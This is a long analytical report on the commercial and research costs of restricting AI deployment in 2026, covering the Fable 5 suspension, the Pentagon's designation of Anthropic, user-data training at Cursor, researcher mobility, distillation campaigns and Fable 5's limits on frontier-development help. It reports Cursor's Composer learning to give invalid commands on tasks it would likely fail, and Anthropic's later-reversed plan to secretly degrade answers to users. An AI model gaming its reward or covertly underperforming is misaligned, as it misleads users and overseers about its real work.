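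Anthropic probably lost less than this estimate. Many customers must have used Opus 4.8 instead, and Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions at no extra cost until June 22. Forrester, a research firm, also expected limited direct losses because companies had only had three days to build Fable 5 into their work. The estimate leaves out customers who stopped using Anthropic's other models because they no longer trusted the supply, but Ramp's data doesn't suggest there were many.

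### Did any model arrive late?

The order and the White House's request clearly delayed sales of two models that already existed. There is no public sign that either delayed another model's development. Anthropic released Opus 5 less than four weeks after Fable 5's return and about eight weeks after Opus 4.8.

This is fairly weak evidence. A model that came out in July was probably well advanced by the middle of June, so any harm to research might show up only in later models. Even then it would be hard to recognise, because developers rarely announce planned release dates that outsiders could compare with the actual ones.

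The order took up some researchers' time. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it, Fortune (2026) reported, while others built the new filter. Anthropic also promised the government dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. If those commitments are large enough, they could slow its own research more in the long run than 18 days of lost sales.

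In the month before launch, Anthropic had also moved staff from other teams to double the number working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. That was too early to be a response to the order, but it may have been a response to the risk of one.

According to Kahn, Dean Ball speculated that people who fear advanced AI, perhaps including some Anthropic employees, might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. A longer suspension might have slowed it, but this one ended before Anthropic had any financial reason to order fewer chips.

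### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began with a $200 million contract it signed in July 2025. Anthropic didn't allow the department to use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

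On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government had never applied this label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Its contractors had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work but could still use it in work for other customers.

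Anthropic described the likely damage differently to different audiences:

- **Customers.** The designation did not affect the vast majority of them, according to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.
- **The courts.** Anthropic stood to lose millions of dollars in government and private contracts, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation*.
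- **Investors.** The company "may experience material revenue losses", it warned in its prospectus, as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Customers might also delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Anthropic's statements to customers, the court and investors don't measure what it lost. A company has good reasons to reassure its customers, stress the harm in court and warn investors about anything that might go wrong.

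The direct loss can't have been large. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). At its July revenue rate, Anthropic earned as much from its other customers in little more than a day as the entire $200 million contract was worth.

The designation could have cost Anthropic more by scaring off private customers, but its revenue grew. In early March, when the journalist Barbara Booth reported that defence contractors were dropping Claude, Anthropic's run-rate revenue was close to $20 billion. By May it had more than doubled. In April, for the first time, more of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic than OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

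The dispute may have won Anthropic some customers. On February 28, the day after Hegseth's deadline, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. But free users bring in little money, and most of Anthropic's revenue growth probably came from companies that used Claude to write software. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the designation, but any loss was small compared with the growth.

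### Who took the military work

OpenAI signed a new agreement with the Defense Department after the dispute. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models. It said it would use models from several companies and "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider." The department had an interest in making the change look easy, but it also had its own deadline to finish by early September.

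Probably nearly all of the work the department took away from Anthropic went to competitors. The department couldn't switch to Anthropic's older models, because the designation covered those too, and it had no intention of giving up AI. The share going to competitors was therefore much higher than in June, when ordinary customers could go back to Opus 4.8. But the contract was worth so little that even a competitor that won all of it would have gained little.

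Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply chain risk in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully against the company, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The California ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), but the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon continue to exclude Claude.

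On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

### What the lost sales could have paid for

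If the June suspension cost Anthropic $315 million in sales, the company lost about $260 million that it could have spent on research, after subtracting what it would have cost to serve the customers. Anthropic spent about that much on research every five days in the first half of the year. Its savings were more than enough to cover the loss, so it did not need to cancel any experiments.

The gain to competitors was probably smaller still. If OpenAI had received a fifth of the $315 million, it would have gained about $63 million, little more than it spent on research per day in 2025. If customers had moved the same work to GLM-5.2, Z.ai would have received only about $6 million, because it charges much less.

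Investors' reactions could have mattered more than lost sales, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The forecasting company FutureSearch used a financial model to estimate Anthropic's valuation. Its pessimistic forecast recovered from about $627 billion to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order, while its central forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. This is one forecaster's opinion, but it fits the idea that investors worry mainly about lasting restrictions.

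At July's sales rate, a year-long ban on Fable 5 would have put about $7 billion of sales at risk, before subtracting what Anthropic would have kept from customers who moved to its other models. A year-long ban on all new models would have cost far more, because Anthropic relies heavily on recent models. Opus 4.8 was a good substitute in June partly because it was only two weeks old when the order came. After a year it would have been competing with much newer models from OpenAI, Google and Z.ai, and many more customers would probably have left Anthropic.

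## User data and staff

Besides earning money, a developer that sells access to its models learns how people use them, and its sales make its shares valuable enough to attract researchers. Restricting deployment can reduce both benefits, and competitors may gain some of the usage data and researchers that the developer loses.

### How use improves a model

Ratings are the simplest information users provide. A user marks an answer as good or bad, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the good ones. Corrections, such as rewriting a paragraph or undoing a change to a program, are more informative because they show what the model should have done.

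An AI agent that spends an hour writing a program leaves a record of every step. If the program passes its tests and the user keeps it, training can make the model more likely to take similar steps again.

Turning a user's reaction into training data can be simple. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding tool that suggests the next piece of code. The tool records a success if the user presses Tab to accept the suggestion, and a failure if the user types something else or ten seconds pass.

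Customers' use of a model also reveals faults and misuse that the developer's own tests missed. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data to find such problems, but collecting data can reduce a developer's sales. Anthropic said the policy "carries real costs for us with customers", and Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons for the company's weak third quarter.

### What Cursor gained from its users

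The coding tool Cursor provides a well-documented case of training on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains its coding model, Composer, in cycles of about five hours:

1. Cursor puts a version of the model into service and collects billions of tokens of people's interactions with it.
2. It converts their reactions into rewards, which are scores for what the model did.
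3. It adjusts the model's parameters to make highly scored behaviour more likely.
4. It tests the new version and, if nothing important has got worse, puts it into service.

The cycle is short because the method works best with data from the version being trained. Feedback on an older version may describe mistakes the new one no longer makes.

Cursor tested an improved version of Composer 1.5 by giving it to some users and the earlier version to others. The improved version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. It also responded 10.3% faster, which may partly explain why users were less dissatisfied.

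Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests code as people type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them 28% more often, according to Plushcap's *Online RL for Cursor Tab*. People therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer that they didn't want.

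These gains are useful for a product, but they don't show that the models became much more capable. The method also needs careful supervision. At first, Cursor threw away examples in which Composer gave an invalid command, so Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor had to change its rewards to correct both problems.

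### What could replace customers' data

Even Cursor trains Composer mainly on simulated coding tasks, an approach that Jackson and colleagues say "has worked very well". A computer can run a program and check the result without customers. Simulating the person giving the instructions is much harder, and live use helps most there. Cursor also started from an open-weight model, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, so its users' data improved a model that already worked.

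Developers can also pay experts to write tasks, correct answers and judge results. Mercor, a company that recruits such experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. Anthropic spent almost 18 times that annual amount on research and development in the first half of 2026. A developer with plenty of savings could therefore still afford a lot of expert feedback if it lost its customers, although experts can't reproduce everything that millions of people try to do.

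Developers also don't train on all the data they handle. Under their 2025 policies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trained on data from business customers or API users by default. Anthropic let people with individual accounts choose whether to allow it. Since businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, a restriction could cost it a lot of money while taking away very little training data. Anthropic would still lose those customers' complaints and bug reports.

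A developer may not need a large share of its traffic. If each of Cursor's cycles used 10 billion tokens, running them continuously would take about 340 billion tokens a week. Anthropic's models handled more than 16 times that on OpenRouter alone in late June 2026. This comparison only gives an idea of the scale, because OpenRouter's customers may never tell Anthropic whether an answer was good.

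Having more users also doesn't guarantee a better model. ChatGPT has had far more users than Claude for years, but Claude overtook it among American businesses in 2026. Meta's apps had billions of users when the company released the disappointing Llama 4.

### Which restrictions cut off the data

A ban on all sales would leave a developer with usage data only from its own employees. Anthropic's staff use its models heavily, so they would still produce a lot of data about coding and AI research. This would be a poor substitute for data about medicine, law or the questions that ordinary people ask.

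A ban on only the newest model removes less data than a ban on all models, but it removes some of the most useful data. In June 2026, Anthropic could still learn from people using Opus 4.8, but it lost 18 days of customers' experience with Fable 5 and the chance to see how people would try to get around its safeguards.

Most narrower restrictions leave nearly all of the data:

| Restriction | Data the developer loses |
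|---|---|
| One country | Mostly data about local languages and needs |
| One use, such as diagnosis | Nearly all data about that use |
| Government or business customers | Little training data, if the developer already excludes them, but some fault reports |
| Competing coding tools | Probably little, because the tool's maker sees whether users keep the code |

Losing user data should slow the restricted developer slightly, and competitors should benefit slightly if those users switch to them and allow training on their data. Cursor's experiments measure what a company gains from such data, but nobody has published a measurement of how much losing users slows a frontier developer's research. The effect of a short restriction is probably too small to notice.

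### Why researchers care about sales

AI developers pay researchers partly in shares, which they usually hand over across several years. Suppose a researcher is still due $4 million of shares, and a restriction lowers their value by a fifth. The researcher would then give up $3.2 million by leaving instead of $4 million, so a competitor could make up the loss with a smaller offer. The restricted developer also has to promise new recruits 25% more shares to offer them the same pay as before.

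Rising sales help an AI developer attract staff by raising the value of its shares. Anthropic shares worth $1 million in February 2026 were worth more than $2 million by May. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that current and former staff at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, gave the chance to own OpenAI or Anthropic shares before a stock market listing as one reason for recent departures. Anthropic can no longer offer this, because it listed in November. OpenAI still can, unless a restriction makes investors doubt its listing.

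Researchers also care about access to compute, influence over what a company builds and freedom to choose their methods, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A restriction might at first help with some of these by freeing chips and reducing the pressure to make products. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

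Well-funded start-ups can lose people even when they don't have to serve customers. By August 2026, four co-founders had left Thinking Machines within a year, and Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. These cases don't show that a lack of sales drove people away, since they may have left for other reasons.

### Who is gaining and losing researchers

The British data company Zeki uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. It compares how many people each company hires with how many leave. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many employees were still at a company two years after joining.

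| | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 67% |
| Meta | 3 | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | 78% |

Zeki's DeepMind figure is for the third quarter of 2026, and the others are for 2025. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about twelve people for every one who left, so its position has changed a great deal since the employees in SignalFire's data were hired.

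Zeki's ratio of hires to departures is a poor measure of loyalty, because a fast-growing company can have a high ratio even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. If they grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7% of the staff it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21%. That difference is still large, but smaller than the difference between their ratios.

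Many departing staff go straight to a competitor. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. That year included the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the June export-control order, so neither stopped Anthropic from attracting researchers. It might have attracted more without them, but its rising valuation probably mattered more to recruits than either action.

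### What Meta got for its money

In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, OODA Loop reported. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), which was compiled automatically, lists 41 publicly reported moves between frontier developers from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, including 13 in June 2025. The list misses moves by people too little known to make the news, so it represents star researchers better than the whole workforce.

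Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios. In 2026, more of the moves on Keenable's list were to OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to tell how much the hiring improved Meta's models, because Meta also spent heavily on compute and reorganised its research.

The hiring drive also made staff more expensive for competitors. OpenAI paid some employees bonuses of up to $1.5 million to stay and gave new staff their shares sooner, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

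This shows how quickly a rich competitor could take advantage of a commercial restriction, although none of it was a response to one. A restricted developer whose shares had lost value would have to spend more to keep its researchers just as its income was falling.

### What people take with them

A researcher who changes jobs can't legally take confidential code or documents, but will remember which experiments worked and which wasted months of compute. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Companies still sue over trade secrets. Apple, for example, accuses OpenAI of using Apple's internal code names to get confidential information from job applicants. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

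A researcher who changes employers brings the new one both their work and their knowledge of the old employer's methods. The old employer loses the work but keeps the methods, because colleagues still know them. Departures can also break up teams. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues followed.

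In *Does the Mobility of R&D Labor Increase Innovation?*, Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde (2015) studied how researchers' job moves affect both their old and new employers. They used records of Danish firms that did research between 1999 and 2004, and compared the movement of research staff with the number of patents each firm applied for. Firms that hired researchers from other companies applied for more patents, especially if the researchers came from firms that already held patents. The old employer also applied for more patents if its researchers left for another firm that patented. Kaiser and his colleagues attribute this to knowledge flowing back, for example when former colleagues stay in touch. They found that, on balance, job moves increased innovation.

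If AI works the same way, a restriction that pushes researchers towards competitors could speed up the whole field. But the study covers ordinary job moves, and a developer that lost half a team at once could suffer much more. Frontier developers also guard their methods closely, so less knowledge may flow back. And since growing firms tend to both hire and patent more, it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the new staff.

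It is therefore fairly clear that competitors gain from hiring a restricted developer's researchers. The restricted developer probably loses, although the Danish results suggest the loss can be small. Zeki and SignalFire measure how many people move, but not how much faster or slower research goes afterwards.

### When Anthropic's foreign staff lost access

The June 2026 order also directly affected Anthropic's research because, under the terms reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company's foreign employees now needed a licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. American export rules count showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export (a "deemed export").

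Keeping foreign staff away from a model takes more than closing their accounts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a deemed export can also happen if they use the model indirectly or if company software automatically sends it their requests. At an AI developer, this could happen through shared coding tools and agents that run experiments.

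There is no public count of the employees affected. Anthropic had roughly 3,000 employees, according to a New York Times report summarised in longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026). *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) cites official data showing 219 approvals for Anthropic staff between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 under the H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers. That equals about 7% of the workforce, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the share affected. Some of those people may have left or become permanent residents, whom the order exempted, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. Other foreign staff have different visas or work abroad, and the German broadcaster DW noted that the order could cover employees in Canada and Britain.

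SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) said many employees could no longer use technology they had helped create. The company's statement on June 12 didn't describe any effect on its research. Foreign staff could still use Anthropic's other models. The New York Times reported that employees' private chats were mostly about why the government had acted, what to tell customers and whether the order would harm the company's stock market listing.

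Foreign employees got Mythos 5 back after two weeks. On June 26, the Commerce Department stopped requiring a licence for them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). They got Fable 5 back on June 30, but the extra four days probably mattered little to research because both products use the same underlying model.

Even on pessimistic assumptions, the delay was short. If half of Anthropic's researchers had lost access and worked half as fast with older models, the company would have lost a quarter of its research labour. According to Greenblatt's equation, that would have slowed progress by about 15%, a delay of about two days over two weeks. The real delay was probably much shorter, because Opus 4.8 was still a good substitute.

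The same exclusion would delay progress by almost eight weeks if it lasted a year. The delay could grow as newer models became more useful for research, and foreign researchers would have a strong reason to join a competitor that could give them its best models. No figures show that researchers left for competitors in June, when the exclusion was too short to make most people change jobs.

Anthropic sees a continuing risk to its foreign staff. Rahman reported that the company warned investors its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it also warned that tighter immigration rules could make recruitment harder. The prospectus doesn't describe any visa action against an employee or say how many employees could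 be affected, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (EconoTimes, 2026).

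## What competitors learn from a public model and what withholding it denies them

A competitor can train its own model on a public model's answers, use the public model in its research, or treat what the public model can do as proof that a goal is within reach. Withholding the model largely prevents the first two, but often not the third.

### Three ways to learn from a model

To distill a model, a competitor trains its own model on a large number of the original model's answers. The most useful answers include the model's reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers. If a developer never sells access to a model, competitors can't collect its answers. They still have the answers they collected from the developer's older models, and they can keep questioning those models and other developers' models.

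A competitor can also use a model as a research assistant, for example to write training software or work out why an experiment failed. Withholding the model slows the competitor more if the next best model available is much worse. Suppose a new model makes a competitor's researchers 50% more productive than they would be without AI, and the next best makes them 40% more productive. By Greenblatt's equation, losing the new model would slow the competitor's research by about 4%, while losing all AI would slow it by 20%.

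The third benefit to competitors is knowing what is possible, which helps them decide where to spend their money. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that solved hard mathematics problems by reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning, but DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, a little over four months later.

Once a developer publishes a model's test scores, competitors know that a better model is possible, even if the developer never sells the model. But the scores don't show them how the developer achieved that performance or which experiments to run. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found no clear breakthrough behind Fable 5 and offered only the common view that Anthropic had improved many parts of its process at once.

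### The accusations of distillation

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to a memo described in the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

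Anthropic made larger claims as the year went on. In June it told two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. (An exchange is one request and its answer.) In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million and attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. In the table, the figures up to February come from Anthropic's announcement that month, and the later ones, for five developers, from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*:

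| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | 13 million |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million |
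| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 |

The periods differ too much for a fair ranking, and not every exchange became training data. Anthropic said Alibaba also used Claude to build software for training its models and to study new model designs. It said Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers over ten days and showed those customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model.

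On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI counted 16,000 attempts from 4,000 accounts to extract its models' hidden reasoning (Downing, 2026, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). This is far below Anthropic's figures, but it covers only one kind of request. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot. Google has described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

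The US government took the developers' side. In an April memo, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused organisations mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the day before the memo, a House committee advanced a bill that would allow sanctions for such distillation. In the memo, the administration mostly promised to share information and help companies coordinate, which Lawfare found underwhelming.

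On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers in a joint advisory. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy.

China rejects the accusations. Its commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", and its embassy in Washington had already denied similar ones (TechRadar, *Extraction and distillation*). China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back its models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against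 Chinese firm lack substance*).

Chinese developers have very probably distilled American models on a large scale. Three American developers have reported such campaigns, and Anthropic says it matched some of the traffic to particular researchers. However, outsiders can't check the developers' records, and Anthropic and OpenAI would both benefit from action against Chinese competitors. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese developers' strategy goes well beyond the published evidence, which consists of request counts and doesn't measure how much distillation improved the resulting models.

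### How much ability distillation passes on

Early experiments suggested that distillation copies style more than ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande et al. (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Raters often judged these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had barely improved on tests of knowledge and coding, except on tasks similar to those in the training data. Starting from a stronger model helped much more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

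Later experiments trained models on records of reasoning and had better results. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. The Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a difficult American mathematics competition before this training and 15 after it.

DeepSeek compared distillation with independent training in its 2025 paper on R1. It trained one copy of a medium-sized Qwen model on 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, and another by trial and error without R1's outputs. On the same competition, the distilled copy scored 72.6%, the other copy 47.0%, and R1 79.8%.

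Distillation is much better for catching up than for taking the lead. The distilled copy closed most of the gap between the independently trained copy and R1, but it didn't overtake R1. The DeepSeek researchers concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger starting models and more large-scale training. Kratsios's memo similarly described Chinese products as cheaper but less capable than the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

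These experiments used models much smaller than today's frontier models and tested them on mathematics, which is easier to test than most work. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and work by AI agents, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected. It didn't publish the size of the improvement.

Distillation is cheap enough to be worthwhile even for a modest improvement. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, Alibaba's 151 million answers would have cost about $7.5 million at Opus 4.8's list price, plus the cost of the questions. That is a tiny fraction of the $53 billion Alibaba promised to spend on AI and cloud computing over three years.

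In 2023, the Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, banned its researchers from distilling competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. ByteDance still built one of China's most popular chatbots, so a Chinese developer can evidently compete without distillation. But ByteDance is much richer than DeepSeek or Moonshot, and a poorer company might have found the ban harder to sustain.

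A developer can also make distillation harder while keeping its model on sale. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90–99% and blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Even a 99% cut may leave a lot of data, since 1% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million. That is almost twice as many examples as DeepSeek used in its experiment, though a frontier developer might need far more.

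### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best models on sale. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, compared them using a general index of test scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). He estimated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. In October, Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity and found a lag of six to seven months.

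Both estimates compare public models, so they leave out unreleased ones. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before selling it, a competitor that is three months behind the public version is five months behind the frontier.

Such a short lag could have causes other than copying. Developers read the same published research, hire from one another and buy training data from some of the same suppliers. China also has many researchers of its own. According to a Carnegie Endowment study cited by EconoTimes, 41% of authors at a leading AI conference in 2025 worked in China and 34% in the United States. A developer can also train specifically for popular tests, which makes its lag look shorter than it is in ordinary use.

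Z.ai's progress in cybersecurity shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model less than six months earlier and never put it on general sale. The company had seen no attempts to distil that model or Mythos 5. Z.ai therefore probably reached this level without copying Mythos directly. But Anthropic says that Z.ai had millions of exchanges with Anthropic's public models, and that a model distilled from them can get better at hacking even if few of the answers are about hacking. Z.ai could also have learned from Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

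A better test is whether the lag grows when copying becomes harder. If Anthropic's safeguards work as well as the company says and other American developers adopt similar ones, Chinese models that depend on distillation should fall further behind during 2027. The models on sale in December 2026 can't settle the question, because their developers may have trained them on answers collected before the safeguards were in place.

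### Fable 5's limits on AI research

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to stop competitors from using its public model Fable 5 for their own research. The model had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a filter detected a forbidden request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic disclosed a fourth restriction only in the model's 319-page system card, a report on its abilities and risks.

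The fourth restriction covered "frontier LLM development" (work on the most capable language models). Examples included software that prepares data for a model's first stage of training, systems that spread training across many chips, and the design of AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text, which said the restriction would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by changing the request, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly altering its parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

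Anthropic's stated reason was that Claude could help other developers build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's without equally good safeguards, though the company was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), enforcing the ban with filters avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

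Researchers objected within hours, partly because the restriction was secret. A user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the question was hard or Anthropic had weakened the model. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models and writes Interconnects, said he couldn't trust Fable 5 for his own work. Many safety researchers were also unsure whether the restriction covered them, because experiments on training safer models can look a lot like ordinary model development.

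The other objection was that Anthropic was using safety to hold back its competitors. Lambert called the measure a "market entrenchment" tactic. Dean Ball said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic would gain more power over it.

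*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, defends the restriction but not the secrecy, arguing that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models even if its motives are partly commercial.

Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days but kept the restriction on frontier development. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and on June 11 the company updated the system card. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 now answers the restricted requests and the user sees a notice. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have Opus answer instead. Anthropic warned that the visible filters might at first flag more harmless requests.

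Howard's objection is strong if the aim is to slow the frontier, because the restriction did not slow Anthropic itself. But as a way to protect a lead, it costs Anthropic very little. Even if 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue came from such requests, that would have been only about $5 million in the third quarter, and Anthropic keeps much of that when Opus answers instead.

Nobody has measured how much the restriction slowed competitors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution is quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) as saying Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible" to use Fable 5 to speed up their own work. But they could still use Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model before Fable 5. OpenAI and Google could use their own models. The restriction probably mattered most to academics and small companies without a frontier model of their own.

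### Other refusals to serve competitors

Developers had already refused to supply competitors, or whole countries that contain competitors, before Fable 5. In each case the excluded party found something else to use:

| Refusal | What the excluded party used instead | Revenue given up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks direct access from China, July 2024 | Chinese models, or OpenAI's models through Microsoft | Not published |
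| Anthropic cuts most of Windsurf's supply, June 2025 | Other sellers of Claude, Google's Gemini and Windsurf's own models | Not published |
| Anthropic cuts off OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI's own models | Not published |
| Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled companies, September 2025 | Chinese models, other American models and Claude through fake accounts | Low hundreds of millions of dollars |

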